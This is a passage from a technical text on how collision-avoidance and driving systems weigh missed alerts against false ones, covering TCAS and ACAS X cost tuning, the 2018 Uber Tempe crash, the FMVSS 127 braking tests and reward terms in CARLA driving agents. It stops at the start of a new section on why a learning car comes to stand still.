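Engineers also use paired runs to find faults. Chludzinski (1999) compared simulated encounters with the "planned encounter" (what would have happened without TCAS) to tell whether TCAS had caused a near-collision or failed to resolve one. The evaluation found 639 simulated encounters between two TCAS-equipped aircraft that ended in a near-collision even though both pilots responded properly.

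### The risk ratio

The usual summary of a system's effect on safety is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a conflict with the system divided by the probability without it. In terms of the six outcomes:

risk ratio = (missed detections + late alerts + induced conflicts) / (correct detections + missed detections + late alerts)

The denominator counts every encounter that would have ended in a conflict without the system. A ratio of 0 means the system prevents all conflicts and causes none, and a ratio above 1 means it causes more than it prevents. Missed detections and late alerts count as *unresolved conflicts*, which happen with or without the system. Dividing the number of unresolved conflicts by the denominator gives the unresolved part of the ratio, and dividing the number of conflicts the system causes gives the induced part.

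| | Unresolved part | Induced part | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.055 |
| Optimised logic, λ = 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.044 | 0.136 |

These figures from Kochenderfer and colleagues are higher than the six outcome counts would give because they include altimeter errors, which the counts omit.

In *ACAS safety studies*, Carpenter (2004) reviews estimates of the risk ratio for airborne collision avoidance systems (ACAS) in general and finds values from 0.01 to about 0.3. He points out that the ratio measures how well the system works, not how safe flying is. It also varies between airspaces because it depends on the existing risk and on how often difficult encounters occur. A perfectly safe airspace would have no conflicts to prevent and might be better off without the system.

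The risk ratio also excludes the cost of alerting. TCAS has the lower risk ratio, but it alerted in 51.1% of the simulated encounters, while the optimised logic alerted in only 13.1%, so choosing between them requires a value for λ.

### Reading the price off a curve

Many designers find it hard to say how many unnecessary alerts are as bad as one near-collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest choosing λ by its consequences instead. The designer computes the optimal logic for each of a range of values of λ, simulates that logic and plots its conflict rate against its alert rate. Each value gives one *operating point*, and together the points form a *system operating characteristic curve*.

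Suppose that 1,000 encounters would produce 14 conflicts if the system never alerted. An alert would lower the probability of a conflict by 0.5 in 10 of these encounters, by 0.1 in 40, by 0.02 in 150 and by 0.001 in the other 800. The system has one chance to alert in each, so the one-step rule applies:

| Cost of an alert, λ | Encounters with an alert | Expected conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0 | 14 |
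| 0.1 to 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.02 to 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.001 to 0.02 | 200 | 2 |
| Below 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.2 |

If a regulator allows at most 5 conflicts per 1,000 encounters, the designer can set λ anywhere between 0.02 and 0.1. This requirement implies a weight for alerts, though nobody had to choose one. Another 150 alerts would prevent 3 more conflicts, so a regulator who accepts 5 is treating 50 alerts as worse than one conflict. If that seems wrong, the requirement needs to change. The designer can instead start with a limit on alerts and choose the λ that gives the fewest conflicts within it.

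Kochenderfer and colleagues traced such curves for their simplified problem by varying λ from 0 to 1 and simulating 10,000 encounters at each setting. With λ near 0, up to 99% of encounters ended without a conflict, but the system alerted far too often. With λ near 1, it almost never alerted, and about 80% of encounters ended without a conflict, the same as with no system. Less predictable aircraft generally made the whole curve worse. If no point on the curve is acceptable, the designer needs better information or better manoeuvres, because changing λ only selects a different point on the same curve.

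The study also proves that an optimal logic lies on the best possible curve. Suppose a logic minimises the probability of a conflict plus λ times the probability of an alert, where λ > 0. Another logic with the same alert rate and a lower conflict rate would have a lower total, so the first logic would not be optimal. The same argument rules out a logic with the same conflict rate and a lower alert rate.

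The proof assumes that the model used to compute the logic is correct, and the 500,000-encounter simulation shows how much depends on that assumption.

| Per 100,000 close encounters | Conflicts | Alerts | Expected cost per encounter at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 311 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Optimised logic | 42 | 13,100 | 0.014 |
| TCAS | 17 | 51,100 | 0.051 |

At λ = 0.1, the value used to optimise it, the new logic scores worse than having no system. It issued about 49 alerts for each conflict it prevented, and at that λ just 10 alerts offset the benefit of preventing one conflict. The optimisation modelled only vertical motion and assumed that the aircraft always meet horizontally. In the more realistic simulation, many pass well to the side of each other. Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledge that the logic doesn't account for these horizontal misses and therefore tends to alert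 too often. They chose 0.1 arbitrarily and call the evaluation preliminary.

In the same figures, TCAS prevented 25 more conflicts per 100,000 encounters than the optimised logic but issued 38,000 more alerts, or about 1,500 for each additional conflict prevented. On these two terms alone, TCAS is the better choice only if the alert weight λ is below about 1/1,500.

### Should induced harm weigh more?

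The cost C + λA is 1 + λ for an induced conflict or a late alert, and 1 for a missed detection. Apart from the small penalty λ for alerting, the cost is the same whether the system caused the conflict or failed to prevent it. Evaluators have often treated the two differently. According to Carpenter, an expert panel of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) set separate upper limits for unresolved and induced collisions in 1989. The panel effectively dropped the limits in 1993 because they depended on how air traffic controllers manage the airspace as well as on the system's design. Carpenter adds that the limits were never met.

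He also describes a fault in an earlier version of TCAS. About once a month, two equipped aircraft came close together after one pilot had followed the advisory and the other had followed air traffic control. People could blame the pilot who ignored the advisory. Then a theoretical analysis found that the same thing could happen when both pilots followed their advisories, and this seems to have made people take the problem seriously.

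A designer can build this preference into the cost by multiplying induced conflicts by a factor k. In the first example, the alert reduced the probability of a conflict from 0.02 to 0.004. If half of the remaining 0.004 is induced, the alert prevents a conflict with probability 0.018 and causes one with probability 0.002. The system should then alert if 0.018 − 0.002k is greater than λ. At λ = 0.01, it should stay silent for any k above 4. The probability of a conflict is then 0.02 instead of 0.004, so the designer accepts five times as many conflicts to avoid causing any.

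The designer can't calculate this from p₀ and p₁ alone, because they are compatible with an induced share anywhere from none to all of the 0.004. Separating the two kinds requires paired runs or a model of what would have happened without the alert.

One argument for treating induced and unresolved collisions alike is that the victims lose as much in either. Carpenter imagines an airspace with ten collisions a year, which a system with a risk ratio of 0.1 would reduce to one. Even if the system demonstrably caused that one, there would still be nine fewer collisions. Anyone who still rejects the system must regard one induced collision as worse than ten it could have prevented. By the same reasoning, and ignoring any penalty for the alerts themselves, the simulated figures for TCAS would justify having no system only if one induced conflict counted for more than about 37 unresolved ones.

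One argument for giving induced conflicts a heavier weight is that an advisory works only if the pilot follows it, and a pilot who has heard of advisories causing collisions may hesitate over the next one. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that simulations can underestimate collision risk if they treat pilots' responses as the same in every encounter. But false alarms may also erode trust, and they are far more common. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, report that some aviation organisations want fewer advisories, especially where they seem unnecessary. If induced conflicts make pilots less willing to comply, more conflicts will go unresolved later, and a good model of pilots' behaviour would already include those. An extra weight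 is a rough substitute for such a model, so a designer who uses both would count the same harm twice.

Liability is a weaker argument than it first appears. Carpenter accepts that authorities who require the system will probably face accusations that it caused a collision, since the odds that it caused any remaining one may be about even. In the simulated TCAS results, induced conflicts were 48% of the remaining risk. But he argues that authorities who don't require the system will be accused of allowing a preventable collision, and that this accusation is more likely and will come sooner. He also doubts that investigators could usually tell, after a real accident, whether the system had caused it or failed to prevent it. A manufacturer may have good reason to be more afraid of being accused of causing a collision, but this reflects its own liability rather than the harm from the collision.

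Another concern is who bears the risk. In about 99,700 of every 100,000 simulated encounters, the aircraft would have passed safely without TCAS, so the system could only cause a conflict. People in those encounters take on a small risk for the benefit of people in the other 300. But passengers do not know before a flight which kind of encounter they will have, and in the simulation the overall risk with TCAS was about one eighteenth of the risk without it. Equal weights therefore seem right for them, and a heavier weight on induced conflicts would leave them with more total risk.

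When ICAO later accepted ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large airliners, the supporting case was based on total risk. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* cites simulations indicating that the new system would reduce the probability of a near mid-air collision.

Designers can also reduce induced conflicts without weighting them more heavily. In one encounter that Kochenderfer and colleagues examined, the optimised logic advised a descent while the other aircraft was climbing towards the same altitude. The other aircraft then levelled off, and the two came into conflict because the logic could not change its first advisory. TCAS also first advised a descent, but it strengthened the advisory in time for the aircraft to cross safely. Allowing the optimised logic to strengthen or reverse its advisories would give it more ways to avoid a conflict, and the designer would then have to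 set a cost for each change.

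## Tuning the costs of an airborne collision avoidance system

TCAS does not use a cost function. As Kochenderfer and colleagues describe it, the system extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and alerts if the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small. It then models a standard climb and a standard descent, each beginning five seconds after the advisory, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then advises the lowest vertical rate that gives enough separation. Engineers added many special rules to handle sensor errors and pilots who respond unexpectedly.

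In 2002, a missing rule in TCAS contributed to a fatal collision between two airliners over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Reversing the other crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, and the TCAS logic did not allow it. Engineers later corrected this fault, but changing the rules is slow. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. The rules also depend closely on the sensors and airspace for which engineers wrote them.

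The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. Its engineers edit costs and models of aircraft behaviour, and a computer uses them to work out when to alert.

### From costs to a lookup table

The computer applies the cost-to-go recursion backwards from the moment of a potential conflict. *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013) describes the state with five variables: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time left until a potential conflict, and the status of the advisory. A grid over these variables has about 15 million states. For each state and each advisory available in it, the table holds the expected cost of issuing that advisory now and acting optimally afterwards.

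The advisory's status records which advisory is on display and whether the pilot is responding. Without this variable, the cost function could not penalize a reversal, because the state would not show that "climb" had changed to "descend". The variable also lets the model account for delays in pilots' responses. In each second after a first advisory or a reversal, the modelled pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond, which gives an average delay of five seconds. When the system strengthens or weakens an advisory, the chance is one in four and the average delay is three seconds.

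Because the system has only noisy measurements in flight, once a second it generates a set of possible states, weights each by its likelihood, and averages each advisory's cost over them. It then chooses the advisory with the lowest average cost. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014) gives an example in which the costs are 0.8 for no alert, 0.9 for a descent, 0.2 for a climb and 0.1 for levelling off, so the system advises the pilot to level off.

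Averaging takes less likely dangers into account, unlike the image software that reports only the most likely label. But *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) explains that the method assumes all uncertainty will disappear by the next second. This can make waiting look better than it is, as it would in a car whose software wrongly assumed it could identify the shape on the road half a second later.

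### What each cost is for

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used five costs in their early version and describe the values as somewhat arbitrary. Asmar's table, which followed several rounds of tuning, has about twenty. These are the main ones:

| Event | 2011 cost | 2013 cost | Events equal to one conflict, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (near mid-air collision) | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Alert, closing vertically at under 3,000 ft/min | 0.01 | 0.0023 | 283 |
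| Alert at over 3,000 ft/min, "do not climb" or "do not descend" | not in the set | 0.0005 | 1,300 |
| Alert at over 3,000 ft/min, any other advisory | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 433 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 | 0.005 | 130 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 | 0.008 | 81 |
| Weakening an advisory | none | 0.001 | 650 |
| Advising a crossing from over 500 ft apart vertically | none | 0.01 | 65 |
| Each unit of change in vertical rate | none | 0.00003 | – |
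| The same during a crossing | none | 0.0004 | – |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 | −0.000000001 | – |

The alert cost serves as λ, the weight of an alert relative to a conflict. For most alerts, its ratio to the conflict cost fell from 1:100 to 1:283, but the added terms raise the total cost of many advisories above 1/283 of the conflict cost.

A *strengthening* raises the advised rate from 1,500 to 2,500 ft/min, and a *reversal* changes the direction. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos gave strengthening a slightly lower cost than reversal because the manoeuvre is less severe. Holland and colleagues add that reversals surprise pilots and may confuse them. These two costs also affect the first alert, because the recursion includes expected future costs. If an alert issued now has a 30% chance of needing a reversal, it carries an extra expected cost of 0.3 × 0.008 = 0.0024, about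 as much as the cost of the alert itself. It may then be better for the system to wait until the right direction is clearer.

The cost for changing the vertical rate favours advisories close to the aircraft's current rate. Asmar does not state the unit. If it is feet per second, telling a level aircraft to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) adds 0.00075, or about a third of the alert cost. If it were feet per minute, the same advisory would add 0.045, as much as 20 alerts, which seems implausible.

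In an *altitude crossing*, one aircraft passes through the other's altitude before they meet. This is occasionally the safest manoeuvre, but the pilot must climb towards an aircraft above or descend towards one below, and the manoeuvre may contradict air traffic control. The table therefore penalises crossings that start from more than 500 feet apart, and it multiplies the penalty for each unit of change in vertical rate by 13 during a crossing.

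The negative cost in the last row rewards the system for not alerting and is meant to make it end an alert once the danger has passed. At the 2011 value, leaving an advisory on for 20 seconds longer than necessary gives up 0.002 in reward, a fifth of the cost of an alert. At the 2013 value it gives up almost nothing, so the reward can do little more than break ties between actions whose costs are otherwise equal.

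Asmar's table also includes rewards for mild advisories, with 0.0004 for telling a pilot to maintain the present climb or descent. He says that the reward for not alerting accrues every second, but he doesn't say whether this one does. Presumably it applies only once, because otherwise a "maintain" advisory could offset its alert cost of 0.0015 in four seconds and then add to the total reward for as long as it stayed on.

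Other costs apply only in particular situations. When the aircraft are more than 650 feet apart vertically and closing at under 2,000 ft/min, any advisory that requires a manoeuvre has an extra cost of 0.1, so it must lower the probability of a conflict by more than 15 percentage points to be worth issuing. A few advisories have a cost of 1, such as "maintain" for an aircraft climbing or descending at less than 1,500 ft/min. A conflict has a cost of only 0.65, so the system would not issue these advisories even to prevent a certain conflict.

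Some costs depend on the recent past, such as how long ago the last advisory began. Including them in the table would require more state variables, so the system adds them in flight. Reversing an advisory within ten seconds of issuing it adds 0.05 to the cost, and advisories near the ground have an infinite cost. The disadvantage is that the table's expected costs omit these additions, so the system plans as if none will apply later in the flight.

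Asmar measured the effect of this shortcut on safety when two equipped aircraft meet and must not both climb. Including most of the coordination costs in the table required five times as many states but lowered the risk ratio only from 0.00185 to 0.00183. With a simpler set of coordination rules, the ratio fell more, from 0.00292 to 0.00228.

### Nine rounds of tuning

Holland and colleagues describe how a team revised the costs nine times in fifteen months. In each round they computed a new table, simulated it alongside TCAS and compared the two on three groups of metrics:

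- Safety, mainly the risk ratio, which they estimated from millions of encounters generated by a model of US air traffic.
- Operational suitability, meaning how often the system alerts in encounters that are not dangerous and how far its advisories push aircraft off their present path. For this they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted, recorded around 21 busy terminal areas.
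- Pilot acceptability, including the number of reversals and crossings, the timing of alerts and the complexity of advisory sequences. The team inspected hundreds of encounters individually and used a flight simulator.

Analysts then listed the deficiencies, ranked the behaviours they wanted and passed both to the people tuning the logic, who looked for the costs responsible for the deficiencies. If no existing cost covered a deficiency, the tuners could add one.

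The goal was for ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every metric. This avoids some of the difficulty of choosing a weight for alerts, since a system that is better on every metric is preferable at any λ. But many different tables might beat TCAS on every metric, some with fewer conflicts and others with fewer alerts, and the analysts still had to choose among them.

In the first three rounds, ACAS X alerted less often than TCAS overall but issued more climb and descend advisories, the kind that disrupts a flight most. A flat alert cost is the likely reason, because it charges as much for a gentle advisory as for a drastic one. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 ft/min towards another. Levelling off would leave a 0.15% probability of a conflict, while climbing at 1,500 ft/min would leave 0.1%. If both advisories have the same alert cost, the comparison is:

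| Advisory | Expected conflict cost | Cost of changing vertical rate | Total, without the alert cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level off (change of 25 ft/s) | 0.00098 | 0.00075 | 0.00173 |
| Climb (change of 50 ft/s) | 0.00065 | 0.0015 | 0.00215 |

Climbing is the better choice when only the conflict cost counts, but levelling off is better once the cost for changing vertical rate is included. The probabilities in this example are invented, but Holland and colleagues made this kind of change when they raised the general alert cost and added a cost based on the difference between the advised vertical rate and the present one. Over the next six rounds, the system replaced many climbs and descents with milder advisories while the overall alert rate stayed low.

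The first version of ACAS X issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, including ten in one 21-second alert sequence that still failed to resolve the encounter. The team raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further one infinite. By the last round, ACAS X issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS. Crossings went from 54% more than with TCAS to 53% fewer.

ACAS X did slightly worse than TCAS on one metric, strengthening its advisories 6% more often, because it starts with the mildest advisory it rates as safe and strengthens it if necessary. TCAS often starts with a climb or descent and then weakens it. In the simulations, TCAS weakened an advisory to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

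### What the tuning achieved

The last version had a much lower risk ratio than TCAS in Holland and colleagues' simulations:

| | Induced part | Unresolved part | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 1.62% | 1.90% | 3.60% |
| ACAS X | 0.81% | 0.67% | 1.48% |

The published parts for TCAS add up to 3.52%, slightly less than the published total. By either figure, ACAS X removed more than half of the remaining risk. Unresolved conflicts fell further than induced ones, so the share of remaining conflicts caused by the system rose from about 46% to 55%. A designer who gave induced conflicts more weight would see a smaller improvement, but still a large one, because both parts fell by at least half. Holland and colleagues say that analysts usually pay more attention to induced conflicts, but Asmar's table weights both kinds equally, at 0.65.

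The reduction in alerts is less certain. The paper reports it as 59% in the abstract and summary table, but as 50% in the discussion of the last round. Both figures compare the overall alert rate with that of TCAS, and the paper does not explain why they differ. Disruptive alerts fell by 28%.

The reduction in alerts also depends on which encounters the simulation includes. About half of the recorded TCAS alerts came from aircraft that were deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically with visual separation, and ACAS X alerted 67% less often in those encounters. Castle's later count, which included parallel approaches, military flights and formation flying, showed smaller reductions. The ninth version of ACAS X alerted in 98,546 encounters, compared with 140,265 for TCAS, a reduction of 30%. The eleventh version, the first tuned to allow for biased altimeters, reduced alerts by only 15%.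 The twelfth reduced them by 33% to 39%, depending on its source of position data.

By 2014, according to Castle, the team had automated much of the search. A program proposed costs, computed the table in five minutes and simulated it in twenty. Analysts reviewed the best candidates each week and changed the search objective to reflect their preferences.

### Separate costs for parallel runways

One set of costs did not suit every operation. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) examines aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. Over six months in 2010 and 2011, these approaches produced 13% of the advisories recorded in busy US regions and 92.6% of those around San Francisco. Pilots often responded to the unnecessary alerts by switching off the climb and descend advisories during the approach, which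 left them without the protection TCAS was supposed to provide.

Normal behaviour on these approaches can look like the start of a collision. An aircraft may turn towards its neighbour to line up with its own runway, weave slightly along the approach path or slowly overtake. The state in ACAS X doesn't include runways or planned turns, so the system cannot distinguish an aircraft that is about to straighten out from one that will keep turning. Changing the costs can partly compensate for this missing information, much as a heavier weight on offset made up for the missing camber in the lane-keeping car.

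Smith tuned ACAS Xo, the variant for special procedures. It applies its own table to a selected aircraft, while ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners, protects against all others. Of 46 design parameters, he judged eight relevant and kept the five that most affected conflicts and unnecessary alerts. His program then searched for the settings that minimised this objective:

0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × unnecessary alert rate

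Each trial computed a new table and simulated it in 100,000 encounters. After 40 trials spread evenly over the permitted settings, the program fitted a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation of the simulation. The model was a Gaussian process, as in the pole-balancing experiment, but here the program chose each further trial by its expected improvement over the best result so far. It ran 80 more trials and found the best settings on the 103rd of the 120.

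At the best settings, unnecessary alerts made up more than 80% of the objective, even though their weight was only 0.05, against 0.95 for safety. The risk ratio was 0.0014 and the unnecessary alert rate was 12.9%, so the weighted terms were 0.0013 and 0.0065. Without any system, 1,429 of the encounters ended in a conflict, so adding or removing one conflict changes the objective as much as about 1,300 unnecessary alerts. This figure holds only for this set of encounters, in which Smith deliberately made serious blunders far more common than in reality. He tried several other pairs of weights and checked his choice against his own ranking of the results.

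Compared with the settings for ACAS Xa, the search raised the alert cost by 50% and cut the cost function's horizontal conflict distance by 72%, to 278 feet. Smith still scored the results using the usual 500 feet. As with the pole-balancing robot, the costs that produce the best behaviour differ from the designer's measure of success. Some trials went too far, including one with a vertical conflict distance of zero, which cut unnecessary alerts to 6.3% but left more than half of the conflicts unresolved.

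| 100,000 parallel approaches | Conflicts | Unnecessary alert rate | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 7 | 35.8% | 2,283 |
| ACAS Xo | 2 | 12.9% | 236 |

ACAS Xo had an advantage here because Smith tuned it on these same encounters. The difference of five conflicts is also weak evidence about safety, whereas the difference in unnecessary alerts covers more than 20,000 encounters. The two conflicts that ACAS Xo missed occurred close to the ground, where both systems suppress alerts. Several other settings in the search left only one conflict, but their unnecessary alert rates were at least 15.3%.

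### Certification and use in 2026

Asmar's costs predate the formal standards work, which Holland and colleagues expected to begin in October 2013, so the certified values may differ. The FAA has since accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS under technical standard TSO-C219, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. FlightGlobal reports that since March 2025, European rules have allowed aircraft that carry more than 19 passengers or weigh more than 5.7 tonnes to use either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS.

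The United States may go further and require ACAS X. After the 2025 mid-air collision near Washington, D.C., the National Transportation Safety Board recommended it for new and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS, AIN (2026) reports. According to a House Armed Services Committee summary, the ALERT Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7613* (2026), would have the FAA set up a committee to recommend requirements for ACAS Xa and the earliest practicable deadlines, so the bill would not impose a mandate directly. The bill passed the House but was not yet law, noted Acron Aviation, an avionics supplier with a commercial interest in a mandate. In June 2026, AIN expected operators to face a mandate for receivers that pick up other aircraft's broadcast positions, and possibly one for ACAS X.

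The other variants serve aircraft that TCAS does not suit. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xp for light aircraft and ACAS Xr for helicopters. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes a simulation of the Washington accident in which only ACAS Xr consistently avoided the collision. This is encouraging, but simulating one accident cannot show how often ACAS Xr would alert helicopter pilots unnecessarily on ordinary flights.

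The International Federation of Airworthiness says that ACAS Xa is in service and is replacing TCAS as airlines renew their avionics. The number of aircraft carrying it is unclear. The reductions in conflicts and alerts reported by Holland and colleagues, Castle and Smith all come from simulation. Confirming them would require monitoring real flights, as the programme that recorded the TCAS alerts did.

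## Cost and reward terms in automated driving

ACAS X withholds an advisory only while its expected costs favour waiting. The automated test cars that Uber ran in 2018 instead followed a fixed rule, called *action suppression*, which suppressed braking for one second after the software detected an emergency. On 18 March that year, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

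### Action suppression and the Tempe crash

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then paused for one second to check whether the hazard was real and look for another path. The human operator could also take over during the pause, but the car didn't alert her when it began. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

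If the danger remained after one second, the software braked up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. If not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software registered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | An unknown object, not moving | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
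| 2.6 | 45 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40 | The same | Alert and gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also had no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. These faults used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact. Action suppression used up another second, so the people who blamed Uber's tuning against false alarms were partly right.

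Removing the pause alone would not have slowed the car much before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. If it had started braking then, with its deceleration rising at no more than 5 m/s³, it would have hit her at about 30 mph instead of 39. Also raising that limit, which is usually a comfort setting, to 20 m/s³, as Uber later did, would have cut the impact speed to about 22 mph, a further reduction about as large as that from removing the pause.

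A cost function that assigns the same cost to every collision would produce the rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable. Suppose a collision costs C at any speed and hard braking costs b. If the car will hit someone either way, braking costs C + b and not braking costs C, so not braking minimizes the total cost. If the collision cost instead grows with the square of the impact speed, slowing from 39 to 22 mph removes about two thirds of it, and braking is clearly worthwhile.

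The NTSB accepted that a short pause may be reasonable in a system still in development, where engineers expect false alarms, but found that the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Uber's designers relied on the operator to act when the software did not. In terms of the alert calculation, they assumed a low probability of a collision if the software did nothing. But people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The board gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

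Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with the braking on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and kept Volvo's system on. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records Uber's statement that false alarms did not increase. But Uber was then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about the 45 mph roads where it had originally wanted action suppression.

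### Testing for missed and false braking

Ordinary cars face the same choice when they brake without the driver. In 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a standard for automatic emergency braking in light vehicles, FMVSS 127. The text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* includes tests for both kinds of error:

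| Test | Car's speed (km/h) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead, driver does not brake | 10–80 | No contact |
| Stopped car ahead, driver brakes moderately | 70–100 | No contact |
| Adult crossing from the right, daylight or darkness | 10–60 | No contact |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars, daylight | 10–50 | No contact |
| Adult walking along the road, daylight or darkness | 10–65 | No contact |
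| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |
| Gap of 4.5 m between two parked cars | 80 | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |

The last two tests cover false activation. A steel plate reflects radar strongly but is safe to drive over, and parked cars on both sides can look like an obstacle ahead. A car can still pass if it brakes lightly for no reason, because the limit is 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²). Braking just under that limit for one second would slow it by almost 9 km/h.

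The standard sets requirements that a design must meet instead of putting a weight on either error, as a regulator might cap the number of conflicts and let that cap determine the alert cost. The no-contact tests cover wide ranges of speed, but the false-activation tests cover only two scenes at one speed in daylight. A car could pass both sets of tests and still brake for shadows, because the standard doesn't limit how often false braking may occur on real roads.

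The no-contact requirement is harder to meet at higher speeds because the car has to decide earlier. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 0.9 g must start 0.6 seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle, when it is 7 metres away. At 80 km/h, it must start 1.3 seconds before, when it is 28 metres away and has less evidence that the obstacle is real. Unless the sensors improve, a designer who raises the speed from which the car must stop will usually have to accept more false braking.

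Carmakers have objected to the standard on these grounds, among others. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports that an industry group asked a court to overturn the rule, calling the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph unrealistic. The group's president had predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers without really improving safety, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

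Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to meet the automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces this as an extension, but the proposal was still open for public comment. The agency cites preliminary tests in which cars from the 2025 model year did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. It also asks for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary.

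Land Line's *NHTSA* describes a federal investigation of heavy trucks, which this standard does not cover. The investigation began in 2023 with 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks had braked when there was no obstacle. In some cases the truck came to a complete stop in a traffic lane.

### The terms of a learned driving reward

An emergency braking system makes one kind of decision. A car that learns to drive by trial and error needs a reward for everything it does, including the long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) published a typical example in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*. Their car drives in CARLA, a widely used simulator, and collects a reward ten times a second:

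| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Progress | 1, minus the difference from the target speed divided by 6 m/s |
| Lane position | −0.5 per metre from the lane centre |
| Heading | −1 per radian away from the lane's direction |
| Comfort | −0.1 if the steering command changes noticeably |
| End of the episode | −1 |
| Collision or traffic violation | A further −1 for each m/s of speed |

Driving half a metre off centre costs 0.25 per step, the same as driving 1.5 m/s too slowly.

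The target speed is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls to zero as the car approaches a red light or an obstacle. A stationary car therefore earns 0 per step on a clear road and 1 per step at a red light. Waiting and obstructing traffic earn different rewards only because the designers specified where a car should stop.

A collision at 6 m/s carries a penalty of 7, which good driving earns back in 0.7 seconds, but it also ends the episode, so the car loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a common choice, perfect driving is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any point onward. The total loss from the collision is therefore about 107, of which only 7 appears in the table. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 would increase the loss to about 1,007 with the same collision weight.

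A reward term that measures a change of state, rather than the state itself, does not penalise a car for remaining in a bad state. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, gave its learning car 1 point per metre of progress towards its goal and subtracted 2 times the increase in the share of the car that was on the pavement. A car that drove fully onto the pavement lost 2 points but regained them when it returned to the road, because the increase was then negative. Apart from discounting, the penalty was the same for driving a hundred metres on the pavement as for driving one. Knox and colleagues found other faults in published driving rewards.

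### Why a car learns to stand still

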